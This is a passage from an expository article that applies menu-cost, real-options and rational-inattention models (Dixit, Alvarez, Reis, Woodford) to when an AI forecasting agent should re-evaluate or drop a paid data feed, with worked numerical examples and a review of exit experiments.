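The formula treats σ as constant, but σ may fall over time if the fresh value moves mainly because the agent is learning. If the feed's true worth never changes and each day's forecasts improve the agent's estimate of it, new data move the estimate less and less. Cohen and colleagues show that the band's width then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, as does the uncertainty of the estimate. The agent behaves as if it were running a standard statistical test, replacing the stored number only when the test rejects it.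 Although the band gets narrower, the intervals between changes grow roughly in proportion to the time already spent learning. An agent that waits one month on average after ten months of data would wait about ten months after a hundred months of data.

### The value of waiting

If the agent re-evaluates as soon as the loss from its current gap would exceed the cost of correcting it, the band is too narrow. An agent that follows this rule and supposes that the gap would otherwise last another year acts when Bx² = ψ. In the worked example, this puts the edge at √(ψ/B), or 0.039, less than a third of the best distance.

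An agent that followed this rule would re-evaluate about 27 times a year, at a total cost of 0.81 a year, more than six times the minimum. It would act as though each correction kept the valuation accurate for a year, when the gap would reach the edge of the band again in two weeks on average. It would also ignore the chance that the gap closes without any action, as when a paid feed regains its value because a free rival becomes unreliable.

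At the edge of the best band, loss accumulates fast enough to equal the cost of a re-evaluation in 29 days, one sixth of the average interval between re-evaluations. This fraction is the same for any values of B, σ and ψ. The rate of loss at the edge is therefore six times the agent's average rate of spending on re-evaluation. An evaluator who knows only that an agent spends $200 a year on re-evaluating a means can estimate that its loss peaks at about $1,200 a year. The estimate assumes that the agent chose its band well, and it includes only the losses that count in the agent's own objective.

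Bertola (2009), in *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty*, explains the value of waiting with an example of an investment that costs 3. Its income starts at 0.10 a year and grows by 2 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Investing immediately would bring a gain of 0.33, so a now-or-never offer would be worth accepting. But an investor who can choose the date should wait about 20 years, until the income reaches 0.15, because the gain is then 0.73 even after discounting. This example has no uncertainty. When the future is uncertain, waiting also reveals whether the action would have been a mistake.

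Earlier menu-cost arguments, such as N. Gregory Mankiw's in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, compared the cost with the loss from a single error, so their threshold varies with the square root of the cost. Dixit finds that hysteresis is "two orders of magnitude larger" when the uncertainty is ongoing. "Orders" here is best read as powers, not factors of ten. If all other constants are one, a cost of 0.0001 gives a threshold of 0.01 under the square-root rule and 0.1 under the fourth-root rule for ongoing uncertainty.

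### Jumps past the edge

Suppose the gap in the worked example is 0.08 when bad news about the feed adds another 0.10. The gap jumps to 0.18, past the edge at 0.138. When the fresh value can jump, the largest possible error is therefore the edge plus the largest jump.

A jump of this kind triggers a re-evaluation at once, so the extra error lasts only until the agent responds. In the earlier example, where a free service cuts the feed's value to $200, the gap becomes 161 log points. Under the purchasing example's price range, the utility then loses $275 a month, or about $9 a day. If the agent responds within a week, the utility loses about $63, which is less than a month's loss at the edge of the feed's band. A jump that stops short of the edge doesn't trigger a re-evaluation, and its effects can last for months.

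An agent that expects large jumps should wait slightly longer before correcting ordinary gaps, because the next jump will force a re-evaluation anyway and a correction made just before it will have brought little benefit. But in a variant of Bertola's example, where the opportunity may vanish at any moment, the investor should act sooner. Bertola warns that models built on continuous random walks give a simple link between uncertainty and delay partly because they leave out such sudden events.

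Jumps may also change how much the fresh value moves afterwards. In *Firm Uncertainty Cycles and the Propagation of Nominal Shocks*, Baley and Blanco (2018) model firms that learn about their own circumstances, which are subject to rare, large and lasting shocks. Each firm's uncertainty moves in cycles and, with a fixed cost of adjustment, so do the frequency and size of its price changes. An evaluator who measured σ in a quiet period would probably predict too narrow a band and too few re-evaluations for the months after a shock.

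### Misjudging the loss

An agent chooses its band using an estimate of the loss curvature. If the estimate is too low, the band is too wide. Because the band's width depends on the fourth root of the estimate, moderate errors do little harm, but errors can also go unnoticed until they are very large.

An agent that underestimates B sixteenfold, using 1.25 when the true value is 20, sets a band twice as wide as the correct one, with edges at ±0.275. It re-evaluates about once every two years instead of twice a year. It calculates the loss at the edge as 0.095 a year, but the true loss there is 1.52 a year, four times the peak under the correct band. The total cost, including re-evaluations, slightly more than doubles.

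The same arithmetic applies when the agent's estimate is right but its objective leaves out part of the loss. If the objective counts only a quarter of the utility's overspending, the band is 41 per cent wider than the utility would choose, and the utility's peak loss is twice as large. If it counts a sixteenth, the band is twice as wide and the peak loss four times as large, as in the case just described.

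The formula is unreliable when the loss is not quadratic. In Marklund et al.'s three-state example, an agent that tested only small errors would estimate B as zero, so the formula would make its band infinitely wide.

### Several valuations at one cost

An agent seldom relies on one stored valuation. The forecasting agent might have ten data sources, and a single planning session might revalue all of them with little more effort than revaluing one. Fernando Alvarez and Francesco Lippi analysed this case in 2014 for a firm that sells several products and pays one menu cost to change all their prices. *Bounds for Standard Errors in Combined Data* (2026) restates their model. The desired prices follow independent random walks with the same volatility and no drift, and the firm's loss is B times the sum of the squared gaps.

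The best rule puts a limit on that sum. With n valuations, the agent re-evaluates all of them when the sum of the squared gaps reaches

√(2(n + 2)σ²ψ/B)

With one valuation, this limit is the square of the band's edge. With ten valuations and the same B, σ and ψ as before, it is 0.038. If nine of them were exactly right, the tenth could be wrong by √0.038, or about 0.195, before the agent re-evaluated, compared with 0.138 for a single valuation with its own re-evaluation cost.

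Such an extreme case is very unlikely, because the other nine gaps would almost never all be zero. Still, in about one re-evaluation in seven, one of the ten gaps would be above 0.138. The typical error, however, is smaller. Because each re-evaluation corrects all ten valuations, the agent re-evaluates about every five weeks instead of every 5.7 months, and the root-mean-square gap falls from 0.056 to 0.040. Sharing the cost therefore makes the valuations more accurate on average but loosens the limit on the error in any one of them.

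The agent follows a strict threshold, but an evaluator who can watch only one of the ten valuations cannot see the sum to which it applies. The agent may replace a valuation that was almost exactly right because the other nine had gone wrong, and may leave alone one that is further off than any it has previously corrected.

### Steady drift

The calculations so far assume that the fresh value is as likely to rise as to fall. When it drifts in one direction, the agent can anticipate part of the coming error. In the extreme case of drift without volatility, the gap grows at a constant rate μ, so every interval has the same length τ.

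If the feed is losing value, the agent does best to store a number so far below the fresh value that the gap starts at −μτ/2, passes through zero halfway and ends at +μτ/2. The average loss is then Bμ²τ²/12 a year, and re-evaluations cost ψ/τ a year. As Alvarez and colleagues show, the sum is smallest at

τ = (6ψ/(Bμ²))^(1/3)

The interval and the largest gap both scale with the cube root of the cost. Narrowing the band tenfold therefore requires a 1,000-fold fall in the cost, compared with 10,000-fold for a random walk. *Inflation and the Distortion of Relative Prices* (2026) uses a menu-cost rule of this kind as a benchmark, with a trigger that approaches zero as the menu cost does.

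With B = 20, ψ = 0.03 and a drift of 0.1 a year, the agent would re-evaluate every 11.6 months and its gap would run from −0.048 to +0.048. If it instead stored the fresh value each time, its best interval would be 37 per cent shorter, its largest error 26 per cent larger and its total cost 59 per cent higher. An evaluator who tests a well-designed agent just after a re-evaluation may therefore find a sizeable error that the agent chose.

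Most real cases have both drift and volatility. A slight drift hardly changes the average interval, because upward and downward trends of the same size must affect it equally. Drift counts as slight when it is small compared with σ²/x̄, where x̄ comes from the fourth-root formula. In the first worked example σ²/x̄ is 0.29 a year, so a drift of a few log points a year would make little difference.

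For the weather feed, σ²/x̄ is only 0.11 a year, while the fresh values fell by about 5 log points a month, or 0.6 a year. If that decline is a real trend, the drift formula is the better choice. With ψ at $800, the agent would re-evaluate about every 16 months. Starting from a fresh value of $1,000, it would store about $680 and wait until the fresh value had fallen to about $460. The largest gap would be 39 log points, close to the 45 calculated without a trend, but the expected wait would fall from four years to 16 months. Until more data confirm the trend, the evaluator can estimate the size of the error much more confidently than when it will be corrected.

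## Means that cost something to take up or give up

An agent can know exactly what a means is worth and still be right to keep it at a loss. Connecting the weather feed may take weeks of engineering, and an agent that cancels it will have to pay for that work again if the feed becomes valuable later. The same cost makes an agent without the feed slow to take it up, even when the feed is worth more than its fee. Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit quantifies both effects. The model assumes the decision-maker always sees the current value, so the delay it predicts adds to any delay from an outdated valuation.

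### Two states, each with an option on the other

A firm in the model is either idle or active. It pays a lump sum k each time it becomes active and l each time it becomes idle again. While active, it pays a running cost w each year and receives a benefit P, whose logarithm follows a random walk with volatility σ. The firm discounts the future at an annual rate ρ. For the forecasting agent, being active means having the feed, P is the feed's fresh value and w is the fee.

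If P never changed, the firm would enter when P covered the running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, w + ρk. It would leave when P fell below w − ρl, since staying puts off the exit cost and saves the interest on it. Uncertainty moves both points, because each state carries an option to switch to the other. An idle firm earns nothing but can enter later. An active firm earns P − w and can leave later. When P has no trend, the two states are worth

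Idle: V₀(P) = cP^(1+α)

Active: V₁(P) = aP^(−α) + (P − w)/ρ

where α = (√(1 + 8ρ/σ²) − 1)/2. The idle firm's whole value is its option to enter, which is worth almost nothing when P is very low. The term aP^(−α) is the active firm's option to leave, which is worth almost nothing when P is very high. The last term is the value of staying active for ever.

The constants a and c are still unknown, and so are the entry trigger P_H and the exit trigger P_L. (These triggers are levels of P at which the firm switches state. They do not start a re-evaluation.) Value matching and smooth pasting, the two conditions that fix the edge of an inaction band, now apply at both triggers and give four equations:

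V₁(P_H) − V₀(P_H) = k and V₁(P_L) − V₀(P_L) = −l

V₁′(P_H) = V₀′(P_H) and V₁′(P_L) = V₀′(P_L)

The advantage of being active over being idle can never exceed the entry cost k, because an idle firm can always pay k to become active. It can never fall below −l, because an active firm can always pay the exit cost l and leave. The advantage rises from −l at the exit trigger to k at the entry trigger, and its slope is zero at both triggers. Between the triggers, the advantage is too small to justify entering and too large to justify leaving, so the firm stays as it is.

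These equations are non-linear in the triggers and usually have no exact formula as a solution, as Weeds (1999) points out for a more general version in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*. A computer can solve them by guessing the two triggers, working out a and c from the smooth-pasting conditions, checking whether value matching holds, and adjusting the guess until it does.

With a running cost of 1, an entry cost of 4, no exit cost, a discount rate of 2.5 per cent and a volatility of 10 per cent, the firm enters at 1.467 and leaves at 0.766. Without uncertainty, it would enter at 1.1 and leave at 1.

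At a P of 1.2, an idle firm should not enter yet, even though operating for ever at that level would be worth 8, twice the entry cost. An active firm with the option to leave is worth 13.5, or 9.5 after subtracting the entry cost of 4. The idle firm is already worth 10.6, because it can wait to see whether P rises further. At a P of 0.9, an active firm is losing 0.1 a year but should carry on. Operating for ever at that level would be worth −4, but the option to leave later is worth 9.3, so the firm is worth 5.3 in total. If it left now, it would be an idle firm worth 4.7.

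### How far a means can fall before the agent drops it

The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies the entry cost.

| Entry cost (k) | Enters at | Leaves at | Distance below running cost at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.04 (two weeks of running costs) | 1.071 | 0.936 | 6% |
| 0.4 (five months) | 1.166 | 0.871 | 13% |
| 4 (four years) | 1.467 | 0.766 | 23% |
| Without limit | Never | 0.642 | 36% |

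With an entry cost of 0.4, the full cost including interest is only 1.01, but the firm waits to enter until the benefit is 15 per cent above that. The effect persists at low volatility. If volatility is 2.5 per cent and the entry cost is 4, the firm enters at 1.21, about 10 per cent above full cost, and leaves at 0.91, about 9 per cent below running cost.

The last row describes a firm that could never afford to return. It leaves when P falls to α/(1 + α) times (w − ρl), which here is 0.64. That is the lowest exit trigger at this volatility when leaving is free, and an exit cost would lower it further.

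In the 1991 paper that treats menu costs, Dixit also derives explicit approximations for investment, which help explain why hysteresis matters even when a decision is only slightly irreversible. When k and l are small, half the distance between the triggers, in log points, is roughly

(3σ²(k + l)/(4w))^(1/3)

This gives 31 log points for an entry cost of 4; the exact figure is 32.5. Because of the cube root, an entry cost a thousand times smaller brings the triggers only ten times closer together. For stored valuations, the same narrowing required a cost 10,000 times smaller. The two cases differ because a firm operating below break-even loses money in proportion to the shortfall, not to its square.

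### Two agents with the same facts

Suppose the weather feed's supplier now charges a fixed $750 a month, and connecting the feed takes 72 hours of engineers' time at $50 an hour, or $3,600, which is 40 per cent of the yearly fee. The feed's volatility was about 22.5 per cent a year, much higher than in Dixit's example. If the feed's value has no trend and the discount rate is 2.5 per cent, the agent should take up the feed when its value reaches $976 a month and drop it when its value falls to $594 a month, 21 per cent below the fee.

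An agent that valued the feed at $1,000 in January would have connected it. By autumn the feed is worth $700, and the agent is right to keep it despite losing $50 a month on it. That autumn, a second utility sets up an identical forecasting agent with the same ends. It runs the same comparison and also values the feed at $700, but it has never had the feed and is right not to connect it.

The two agents have the same goals, information and intelligence. To predict whether an agent has the feed when its value lies between $594 and $976, an evaluator needs to know which trigger the value crossed last. A temporary event can therefore determine whether an agent has the feed for years afterward. If a rival source goes offline for two months and the feed's value rises above $976, the second agent will connect it, and will keep it when the rival returns and the value falls back to $700.

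Exit costs push the triggers further apart. If cancelling the feed also means spending $500 to find another source for the maintenance planner, the exit trigger falls to $587. The entry trigger rises to $987, because an agent that foresees an expensive exit is more reluctant to enter. An agent that ignores the planner's costs will be slightly too quick to enter and to exit.

An outdated valuation can delay the exit much further. With the band of about 45 log points from the purchasing example, the agent would leave the stored $1,000 unchanged until the fresh value had fallen to about $640. It would then store $640 and keep the feed, because $640 is above the $594 trigger. The next re-evaluation would come at about $410, when the agent was losing $340 a month. An agent deciding whether to keep or drop something should therefore re-evaluate sooner when its stored valuation is close to a trigger.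 The band formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same loss curve everywhere.

### When more volatility doesn't mean more patience

In Dixit's model, higher volatility widens the gap between the triggers because P follows a random walk, in which every shock is permanent on average. Richard Baldwin's 1989 paper *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* criticises earlier work for assuming that firms believe in one particular process of this kind. It allows a broad class of processes, including those in which firms' expectations match how the value actually moves. The gap still tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but the effect of volatility depends on the process.

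Suppose instead that each month's value is an independent draw, so that a bad month is no evidence about the next. The future advantage of already having the feed is then the same whatever happens this month, so the triggers, measured in one month's value, lie exactly k + l apart regardless of volatility. For the feed, that distance is $3,600. If the feed is worth a little more than its fee in an average month, an agent that has already connected it should keep it through almost any bad month.

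The persistence of shocks matters as well as their volatility. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that more persistent shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to exit and narrow the band for marginal ones. An agent should be more patient with a feed that has lost value because of two weeks of faulty readings than with one that faces a permanent free rival, even if the fall in value is the same. An evaluator should therefore check how long past movements lasted as well as how large they were, since size alone cannot distinguish these cases.

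A steady trend changes the answer even more. If the feed's decline of about 5 log points a month is a real trend, the agent has little reason to wait for a recovery, so the exit trigger rises from $594 to about $718, only 4 per cent below the fee. The entry trigger rises to about $1,400 because the agent would have little time to earn back the set-up cost. Connecting the feed at $1,000 in January would then have been a mistake. Until there is enough data to tell whether the trend is real, an evaluator can't say whether an agent that keeps the feed at $650 is sensibly patient or much too slow.

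Uncertainty can even make a firm leave early. Weeds models a firm that pays for research until it makes a discovery, which comes at a random time and which it then sells for a lump sum. The market value of the patent fluctuates, so if the discovery comes during a slump, the firm has to accept a low price for something it could have sold for more later. By pausing its research, the firm keeps the chance to make the discovery in better times. When sunk costs are small and discovery is likely to come quickly, the firm stops while its expected profits are still positive. The feed differs because using it today doesn't use up its future value. An agent paying a broker to sell a surplus power contract would be closer to Weeds's firm, and might sensibly suspend the broker before the fees exceeded the expected gain.

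### Money already spent and the cost of coming back

In Dixit's model, the entry cost affects the exit trigger only because the firm would have to pay it again to return. Keeping a loss-making feed to avoid paying to reconnect it later is therefore different from the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting money already spent influence a decision about the future.

Two variations on the feed example separate the past payment from the future one. In the first, the supplier connected the feed for free in January but would charge $3,600 to reconnect it. The agent has paid nothing for the connection, but it should still keep the feed until the value falls to $594. In the second, the agent paid $3,600 in January but can cancel and resume at any time without a reconnection fee. It should therefore drop the feed as soon as the value falls below $750. An agent that keeps the feed just as long in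 the second case as in the first is responding to the money it has already spent.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it can be rational to take past spending into account because of the information it carries, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. For example, an agent that has spent most of its budget on connecting one feed may be unable to afford switching to a better one.

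The argument from information also applies to stored valuations. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor who starts a two-stage project and later remembers what the first stage cost but not the profit forecast. The investor would not have paid a high initial cost without a promising forecast, so the cost is evidence of what the forecast was. Suppose the forecasting agent's notes record the $3,600 payment but no longer include the January comparison. If the agent followed the entry rule, the feed must have been worth at least $976 a month in January. That is a good reason to lean towards keeping the feed, though this inference goes out of date just as a stored valuation does.

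Past costs can also count against a project if expensive early stages tend to precede expensive later ones. For example, a feed that took three times the expected effort to connect may also need more repairs. In a survey that Baliga and Ely cite, the more dry wells the company had already drilled, the less willing petroleum geologists were to continue exploring a site.

In Baliga and Ely's experiment, participants learned a project's profit and initial cost, and later the cost of completing it. When all the figures stayed in view, participants were less likely to finish projects that had been expensive to start, as if they were adding the old cost to the new one. When they had to recall the profit from memory, the tendency reversed, and they were roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to finish a project with a high initial cost than one with a low one. The reversal fits the memory theory.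 The bias when all the figures were visible doesn't follow directly from that theory, but Baliga and Ely suggest it may be a habit from settings where early costs predict later ones. The practical lesson for an agent is to store the reasons for a valuation along with the number.

IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, who argue that people often have incomplete preferences, meaning they can't rank some options, and that sticking with an earlier choice can then be a rational way to stay consistent. This argument could justify an agent's keeping one of two feeds it cannot compare. It gives much less support to keeping a feed that the agent has valued at less than $594.

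### Whether people hold on for longer than they should

Experiments on exit usually use a simplified problem in which participants own a project with an uncertain income, can give it up at any time before a deadline, and cannot return. The options model gives the best exit trigger for each period. Researchers compare participants' choices with that trigger and with the simpler rule of leaving as soon as the project's present value falls below what it could be sold for. These studies show which explanations of a late exit an evaluator needs to distinguish, but people are only a rough guide to software agents. Experiments on escalation of commitment in language models provide more direct evidence about those agents.

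In *Disinvestment Behaviour of Agricultural Entrepreneurs* (2011), Maart, Mußhoff and colleagues gave 63 farmers a project whose payment started at 1,000 points and then rose or fell by a fixed amount each period. Farmers could give it up for 11,000 points, which would earn 1,100 a period in interest, so under the simple rule they should nearly always have given it up at once. Under the options model, they should have waited until the payment fell to 858 points if it moved in steps of 200, or to 495 if it moved in steps of 500. Both thresholds rose towards 1,100 as the deadline approached.

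On average, the farmers left in period 6.2, whereas the options model predicted 4.4 and the simple rule 0.4. The farmers left too late in 52 per cent of rounds, too early in 22 per cent, and at the right time in the rest. The size of the steps made almost no difference to when they left, but this is only weak evidence that they ignored volatility. Larger steps lower the trigger but also bring the payment down to it faster, so the options model predicted exits only about two thirds of a period later.

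The delay was smaller in *Does timing matter?* (2014), in which Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff asked 135 farmers to decide when to abandon an irrigation system. When farmers did abandon it, they did so in year 4.0 on average, compared with 3.2 under the options model and 0.2 under the simple rule. About 46 per cent of decisions were later than was optimal under the options model, and 38 per cent were earlier.

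The same farmers also decided when to buy an irrigation system, and 59 per cent of those decisions came too early. Buying too early and selling too late suggests that both of their triggers are too low, as they would be if people overvalued having the system. If they had only exaggerated the value of waiting, they would have bought too late as well. With each repetition, farmers bought 0.17 years later, which was closer to the model's timing, but their exits showed no significant improvement.

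A rival explanation is that many apparent mistakes are sensible choices by people who dislike risk. In *Do People Disinvest Optimally?* (2015), Hey and Mari gave 74 people 15 exit problems each and looked for the rule that best matched each person's choices. Only five people's choices best fitted indifference to risk, while most people's fitted aversion better. Looking only a few periods ahead tied as the best explanation for just two of the people who were not indifferent to risk.

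There are two reasons for caution. First, a rule with an adjustable degree of risk aversion includes indifference to risk as a special case, so it can never fit worse than a rule that assumes indifference. Second, the more risk-averse farmers left earlier in both farmer experiments, which measured risk aversion separately with a set of lotteries. Hey and Mari point to theoretical work in which risk aversion can delay exit, depending on what the person is trying to maximise, so the disagreement may come from how each study models the farmers' aims.

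Yu (2025), in *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, found no consistent tendency towards late exit. In the experiment, 422 American adults each ran 12 imaginary businesses whose incomes fell by an average of $4 a round. Nobody left at the best time in every game. About 8 per cent always left early, 10 per cent always left late, and the other 82 per cent were inconsistent. Raising the cost of leaving had no significant effect, as theory predicts for someone indifferent to risk, because participants had to pay the cost whenever they left and there was no discounting. In one version, participants read that they had already put $9 million and 32 months into the business. This made no significant difference to their exits when they knew the odds, although an imaginary investment may influence people less than a real one.

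A late exit can come from a trigger that is too low or from a valuation that is too high. Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017), in *Equity stakes and exit*, designed an experiment to separate the two. One group received a firm's cash flows and decided when to close it. The other group earned money only for assessing the firm's profitability accurately. Those with a stake closed the firm late because they discounted bad news and stayed too optimistic. Given those beliefs, their decisions were nearly optimal. Those without a stake had more accurate beliefs and would have left at nearly the right time.

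An evaluator who finds an agent still paying for a feed worth $500 should therefore ask for the agent's current valuation before concluding that its exit trigger is wrong. If the agent values the feed at $700, staying is correct given that valuation, and the error is in the valuation itself. If it values the feed at $500 and still renews, the evaluator can check whether it expects an unusually high cost of reconnecting. An agent scored on how well the feed performs has the same kind of stake as the owners in the experiment, so a separate system without that stake should produce the valuation.

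## When the error cannot be seen without paying to look

A simple threshold rule, which updates a stored value only when its error is large enough, is of little use to an agent that can measure the error only by calculating a new value. By then the agent has done most of the work of re-evaluation, so it may as well store the new value however small the error is, unless the change would disrupt other people.

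Adjustment costs may not fully explain why people leave many decisions unchanged for so long. In lecture slides, Stevens (2022) notes that estimates of these costs are small relative to the length of inaction, and offers inattention as an alternative explanation. Information is plentiful but hard to gather and use, so decision-makers weigh the effort against the benefit and settle for incomplete knowledge.

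### Looking on a schedule

Suppose the agent sees nothing between re-evaluations, pays φ to learn the fresh value, and can then store it for free. *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) solves this kind of problem for a firm that pays to acquire, absorb and process information. The firm rationally ignores the news most of the time and updates only occasionally. Because it cannot see the gap grow between updates, it has to choose a date for the next update rather than a gap size that triggers one.

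The best interval follows from the same kind of balancing as the band. The gap is zero just after a look, and its expected square then grows by σ² a year. If the agent looks every τ years, the expected square averages σ²τ/2, and the total cost per year is

φ/τ + Bσ²τ/2

The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2φ/(Bσ²))

With B = 20 and σ = 0.2, as in the earlier example, and φ = 0.03, the agent looks every 0.27 years, or about every 100 days. The interval varies with the square root of the cost of looking, so if looking cost a hundredth as much, the agent would look only ten times as often.

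The gap the agent finds follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ√τ, or about 0.105. The gap is smaller than 0.07 in either direction at half of all looks, larger than 0.2 at one in twenty, and larger than 0.27 at one in a hundred. The error has no maximum, so an evaluator can say exactly when this agent will next re-evaluate but cannot promise that the feed will still be worth at least $800 when it does.

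An agent that saw the gap for free and paid the same 0.03 for each correction would never let the error exceed 0.138, as long as the fresh value moved smoothly. The agent on a schedule has a larger error than that about 7 per cent of the time. It also re-evaluates more often, and its total cost is 0.219 a year, compared with 0.126 for the agent that sees the gap. It should therefore pay at most about 0.09 a year for an indicator that always shows the gap perfectly.

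A known trend doesn't require extra looks. If the agent is sure that the feed loses 5 per cent of its value each month, it can store that schedule along with the $1,000 and look only as often as the unpredictable movements justify. Alvarez and colleagues show that the best interval between looks is then the same as with no trend. They also find that when changing the number has its own cost and the trend is slow, the agent does better to leave the number fixed between looks.

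Looking at irregular intervals leads to larger average losses than looking equally often at regular ones. Purely random timing doubles the average squared gap, and with it the average loss, because the gap grows largest in the occasional very long interval. Irregular timing also matters across a group of agents. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2015), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers*, find that monetary shocks have large real effects in models of this kind only if the times between observations are long, highly variable, or both.

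### Looking first, then deciding

Most agents, including the forecasting agent, pay both to look at a stored valuation and to change it. The 2010 model by Alvarez and colleagues covers this case. On each review date, the agent pays φ and learns the gap. If the gap lies outside the band, the agent also pays ψ and resets the gap to zero; otherwise it keeps the stored valuation. Either way, it then chooses its next review date.

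After a correction, it waits for

τ̂ = √(2(φ + Pψ)/(Bσ²))

where P is the chance that the next look will lead to a change. This is the schedule formula with the cost of a look replaced by the expected bill, which is φ for certain and ψ with probability P. The edge of the band is at x̄ = zσ√τ̂, where z solves

z²(2φ/ψ + 2P) = 1

and P is the chance that a standard normal variable lies more than z away from zero. If φ and ψ are both 0.03, z is 0.56 and P is 57 per cent. The agent waits 125 days after a correction, and the edge lies at ±0.066.

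The wait is longer than the single-cost figure of 100 days because a look tends to lead to further spending. The edge is less than half the 0.138 that the fourth-root formula gives for an agent that can see the gap for free. That agent can let a gap of 0.1 run, since it will see at once if the gap grows. An agent that has just paid to look, and would soon have to pay again to monitor the same gap, does better to correct it now.

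When the agent leaves a gap of x uncorrected, it brings the next look forward:

τ(x) = τ̂ − (x/σ)²

The rule keeps the expected squared gap at the next look the same, whatever gap the agent found this time. A gap that starts at x has an expected square of x² + σ²τ after τ years, and the rule sets τ so that this always equals σ²τ̂. The agent should therefore check again sooner when x is further from zero.

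| Gap found | What the agent does | Days until the next look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the stored valuation | 125 |
| 0.03 | Keeps it | 117 |
| 0.05 | Keeps it | 103 |
| 0.065 | Keeps it | 87 |
| 0.07 or more | Replaces it | 125 |

This agent looks about three times a year and changes its valuation 1.75 times a year. It never makes a correction smaller than 0.066, but the errors it may find still have no upper limit. After a correction, it cannot make another before day 125. It very likely makes one that day, but if it doesn't, it cannot make one until its next look, 87 to 125 days later.

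The formulas are approximations that hold only if looking costs at least about a fifth as much as changing. Below that ratio, the agent checks almost continuously and the model becomes the menu-cost model.

For the weather feed, φ is $300 for the 50-day test and ψ is $500 for the staff time. The agent would wait 23 months after a correction and then change the number only if it was wrong by more than 21 log points. On average it would look every 21 months and make a change every three and a half years. The earlier calculation put both costs into ψ and gave a band of 45 log points, so the band depends heavily on whether the test is needed to see the gap or only to correct it. (All these figures assume that the feed's recent decline is not a lasting trend.)

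### How often firms review prices without changing them

Surveys give some support to the idea that reviewing a price and changing it are separate decisions. The questions cover how often firms review the price of their main product "without necessarily changing it" and how often they change it. Alvarez and colleagues compile the answers for the median firm.

| | Reviews a year | Changes a year |
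|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 2.7 | 1 |
| Canada | 12 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 1.4 |

In the euro area, 43 per cent of firms review their price at least four times a year, but only 14 per cent change it that often. This doesn't fit a model with only an observation cost, in which every review leads to a change, or one with only a menu cost, in which the firm reviews its price constantly.

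The exact figures are unreliable because most surveys offered only a few fixed answers, such as yearly, quarterly or monthly, so a small shift in the sample can double the median. The US survey also had only about 200 firms. Belgium's questionnaire treated the two questions alike, and 80 per cent of firms there said they reviewed and changed prices equally often. Alvarez and colleagues consider one to two reviews per change the most reliable estimate.

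The ratio of reviews to changes is useful because in their model it depends almost entirely on the relative size of the two costs. Two reviews per change imply that a change costs about 1.7 times as much as a review, the same ratio as for the weather feed. An evaluator who can count both an agent's reviews and its changes can therefore estimate ψ/φ without measuring either cost. If an agent reviews twice per change, counting only the changes would miss about half of its reviews.

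### A threshold without a sharp edge

An agent usually knows something about its error between reviews. It may sense that the feed is less useful than it was, without being able to say by how much. *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing* (Woodford, 2008) models a firm in this position. A full review has a fixed cost and reveals everything. Between reviews, the firm can buy rougher information at a cost of θ per unit, which it must use to decide whether a full review is worthwhile.

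Woodford measures information by how much it reduces entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in communication theory, and lets the firm choose any signal. The best signal is a yes or no on whether to review now, because a more detailed one would cost more without improving the decision. The signal is sometimes wrong, because making it more reliable would also cost more.

The result is a hazard that rises with the gap. If Λ is the chance of a review this month, Λ̄ is its average, and L is the gain from a review minus its cost, then

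ln(Λ/(1 − Λ)) = ln(Λ̄/(1 − Λ̄)) + L/θ

When information is free (θ = 0), the firm reviews whenever the gain from a review exceeds its cost, so it never reviews while the error is inside a band and always reviews once the error is outside it. As θ rises, the probability of a review depends less on L, the gain minus the cost, and changes more gradually near the edges of the band. When θ is extremely large, L has no effect and the firm reviews at random, as in Calvo's model.

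Woodford computes examples in which a review costs half a month's revenue. The last column of this table follows from the equation, because L equals minus the cost of the review when the price needs no change.

| Cost of information (θ, in months of revenue) | Average chance of a review each month | Spending on reviews (share of revenue) | Chance of a review when the price is already right |
|---|---|---|---|
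| 0 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% | 17% |
| 50 | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| Without limit | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Woodford considers a θ of about 5 the most realistic for US prices. At that level, the firm spends about 2 per cent of its revenue on deciding when to review, and gets less than 1 per cent of the information it would need to decide perfectly. The gain from a review would have to exceed its cost by more than seven months' revenue for the firm to have an even chance of reviewing within the month. Poor information also makes the firm spend more on full reviews, because many of them come at the wrong time.

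The hazard needn't be symmetric. In Woodford's examples, a price that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, so the chance of a review rises faster for errors in that direction. In the purchasing example, undervaluing the feed by 45 log points costs more than overvaluing it by the same amount, so an agent with vague awareness would tend to notice undervaluation sooner.

Even an inattentive firm notices a very large shock, and almost all firms then review at once. But for ordinary shocks at a θ of 5, the hazard is so flat that Calvo's model is a fair approximation. An evaluator could estimate such an agent's average wait but would learn little from the current gap about when it will next re-evaluate.

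Woodford assumes that the firm must pay even to recall when it last reviewed its price, and in his model it does better to spend that money on learning about the gap. If memory were free and other information very expensive, the firm would review at fixed intervals, as in Reis's model. A software agent whose notes carry dates is probably closer to Reis's case, but one that sees "$1,000 a month" with no date beside it is closer to Woodford's.

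*Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021) derives a similar rising hazard from a different starting point. In one version of its framework, the decision-maker already has all the facts, but working out the best action from them takes effort. More effort makes the right choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it. This version describes an agent that has a year of forecasts on file and has not run the comparison.

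### Switching between stored values

Frequent changes in a number don't prove that anyone has re-evaluated it. In *Coarse Pricing Policies*, Stevens (2018) studied weekly prices for about 185,000 products in US shops to find when the whole pattern of a product's prices changed. Typically a price changed every three weeks, but it moved among only three values, and that set lasted about seven months.

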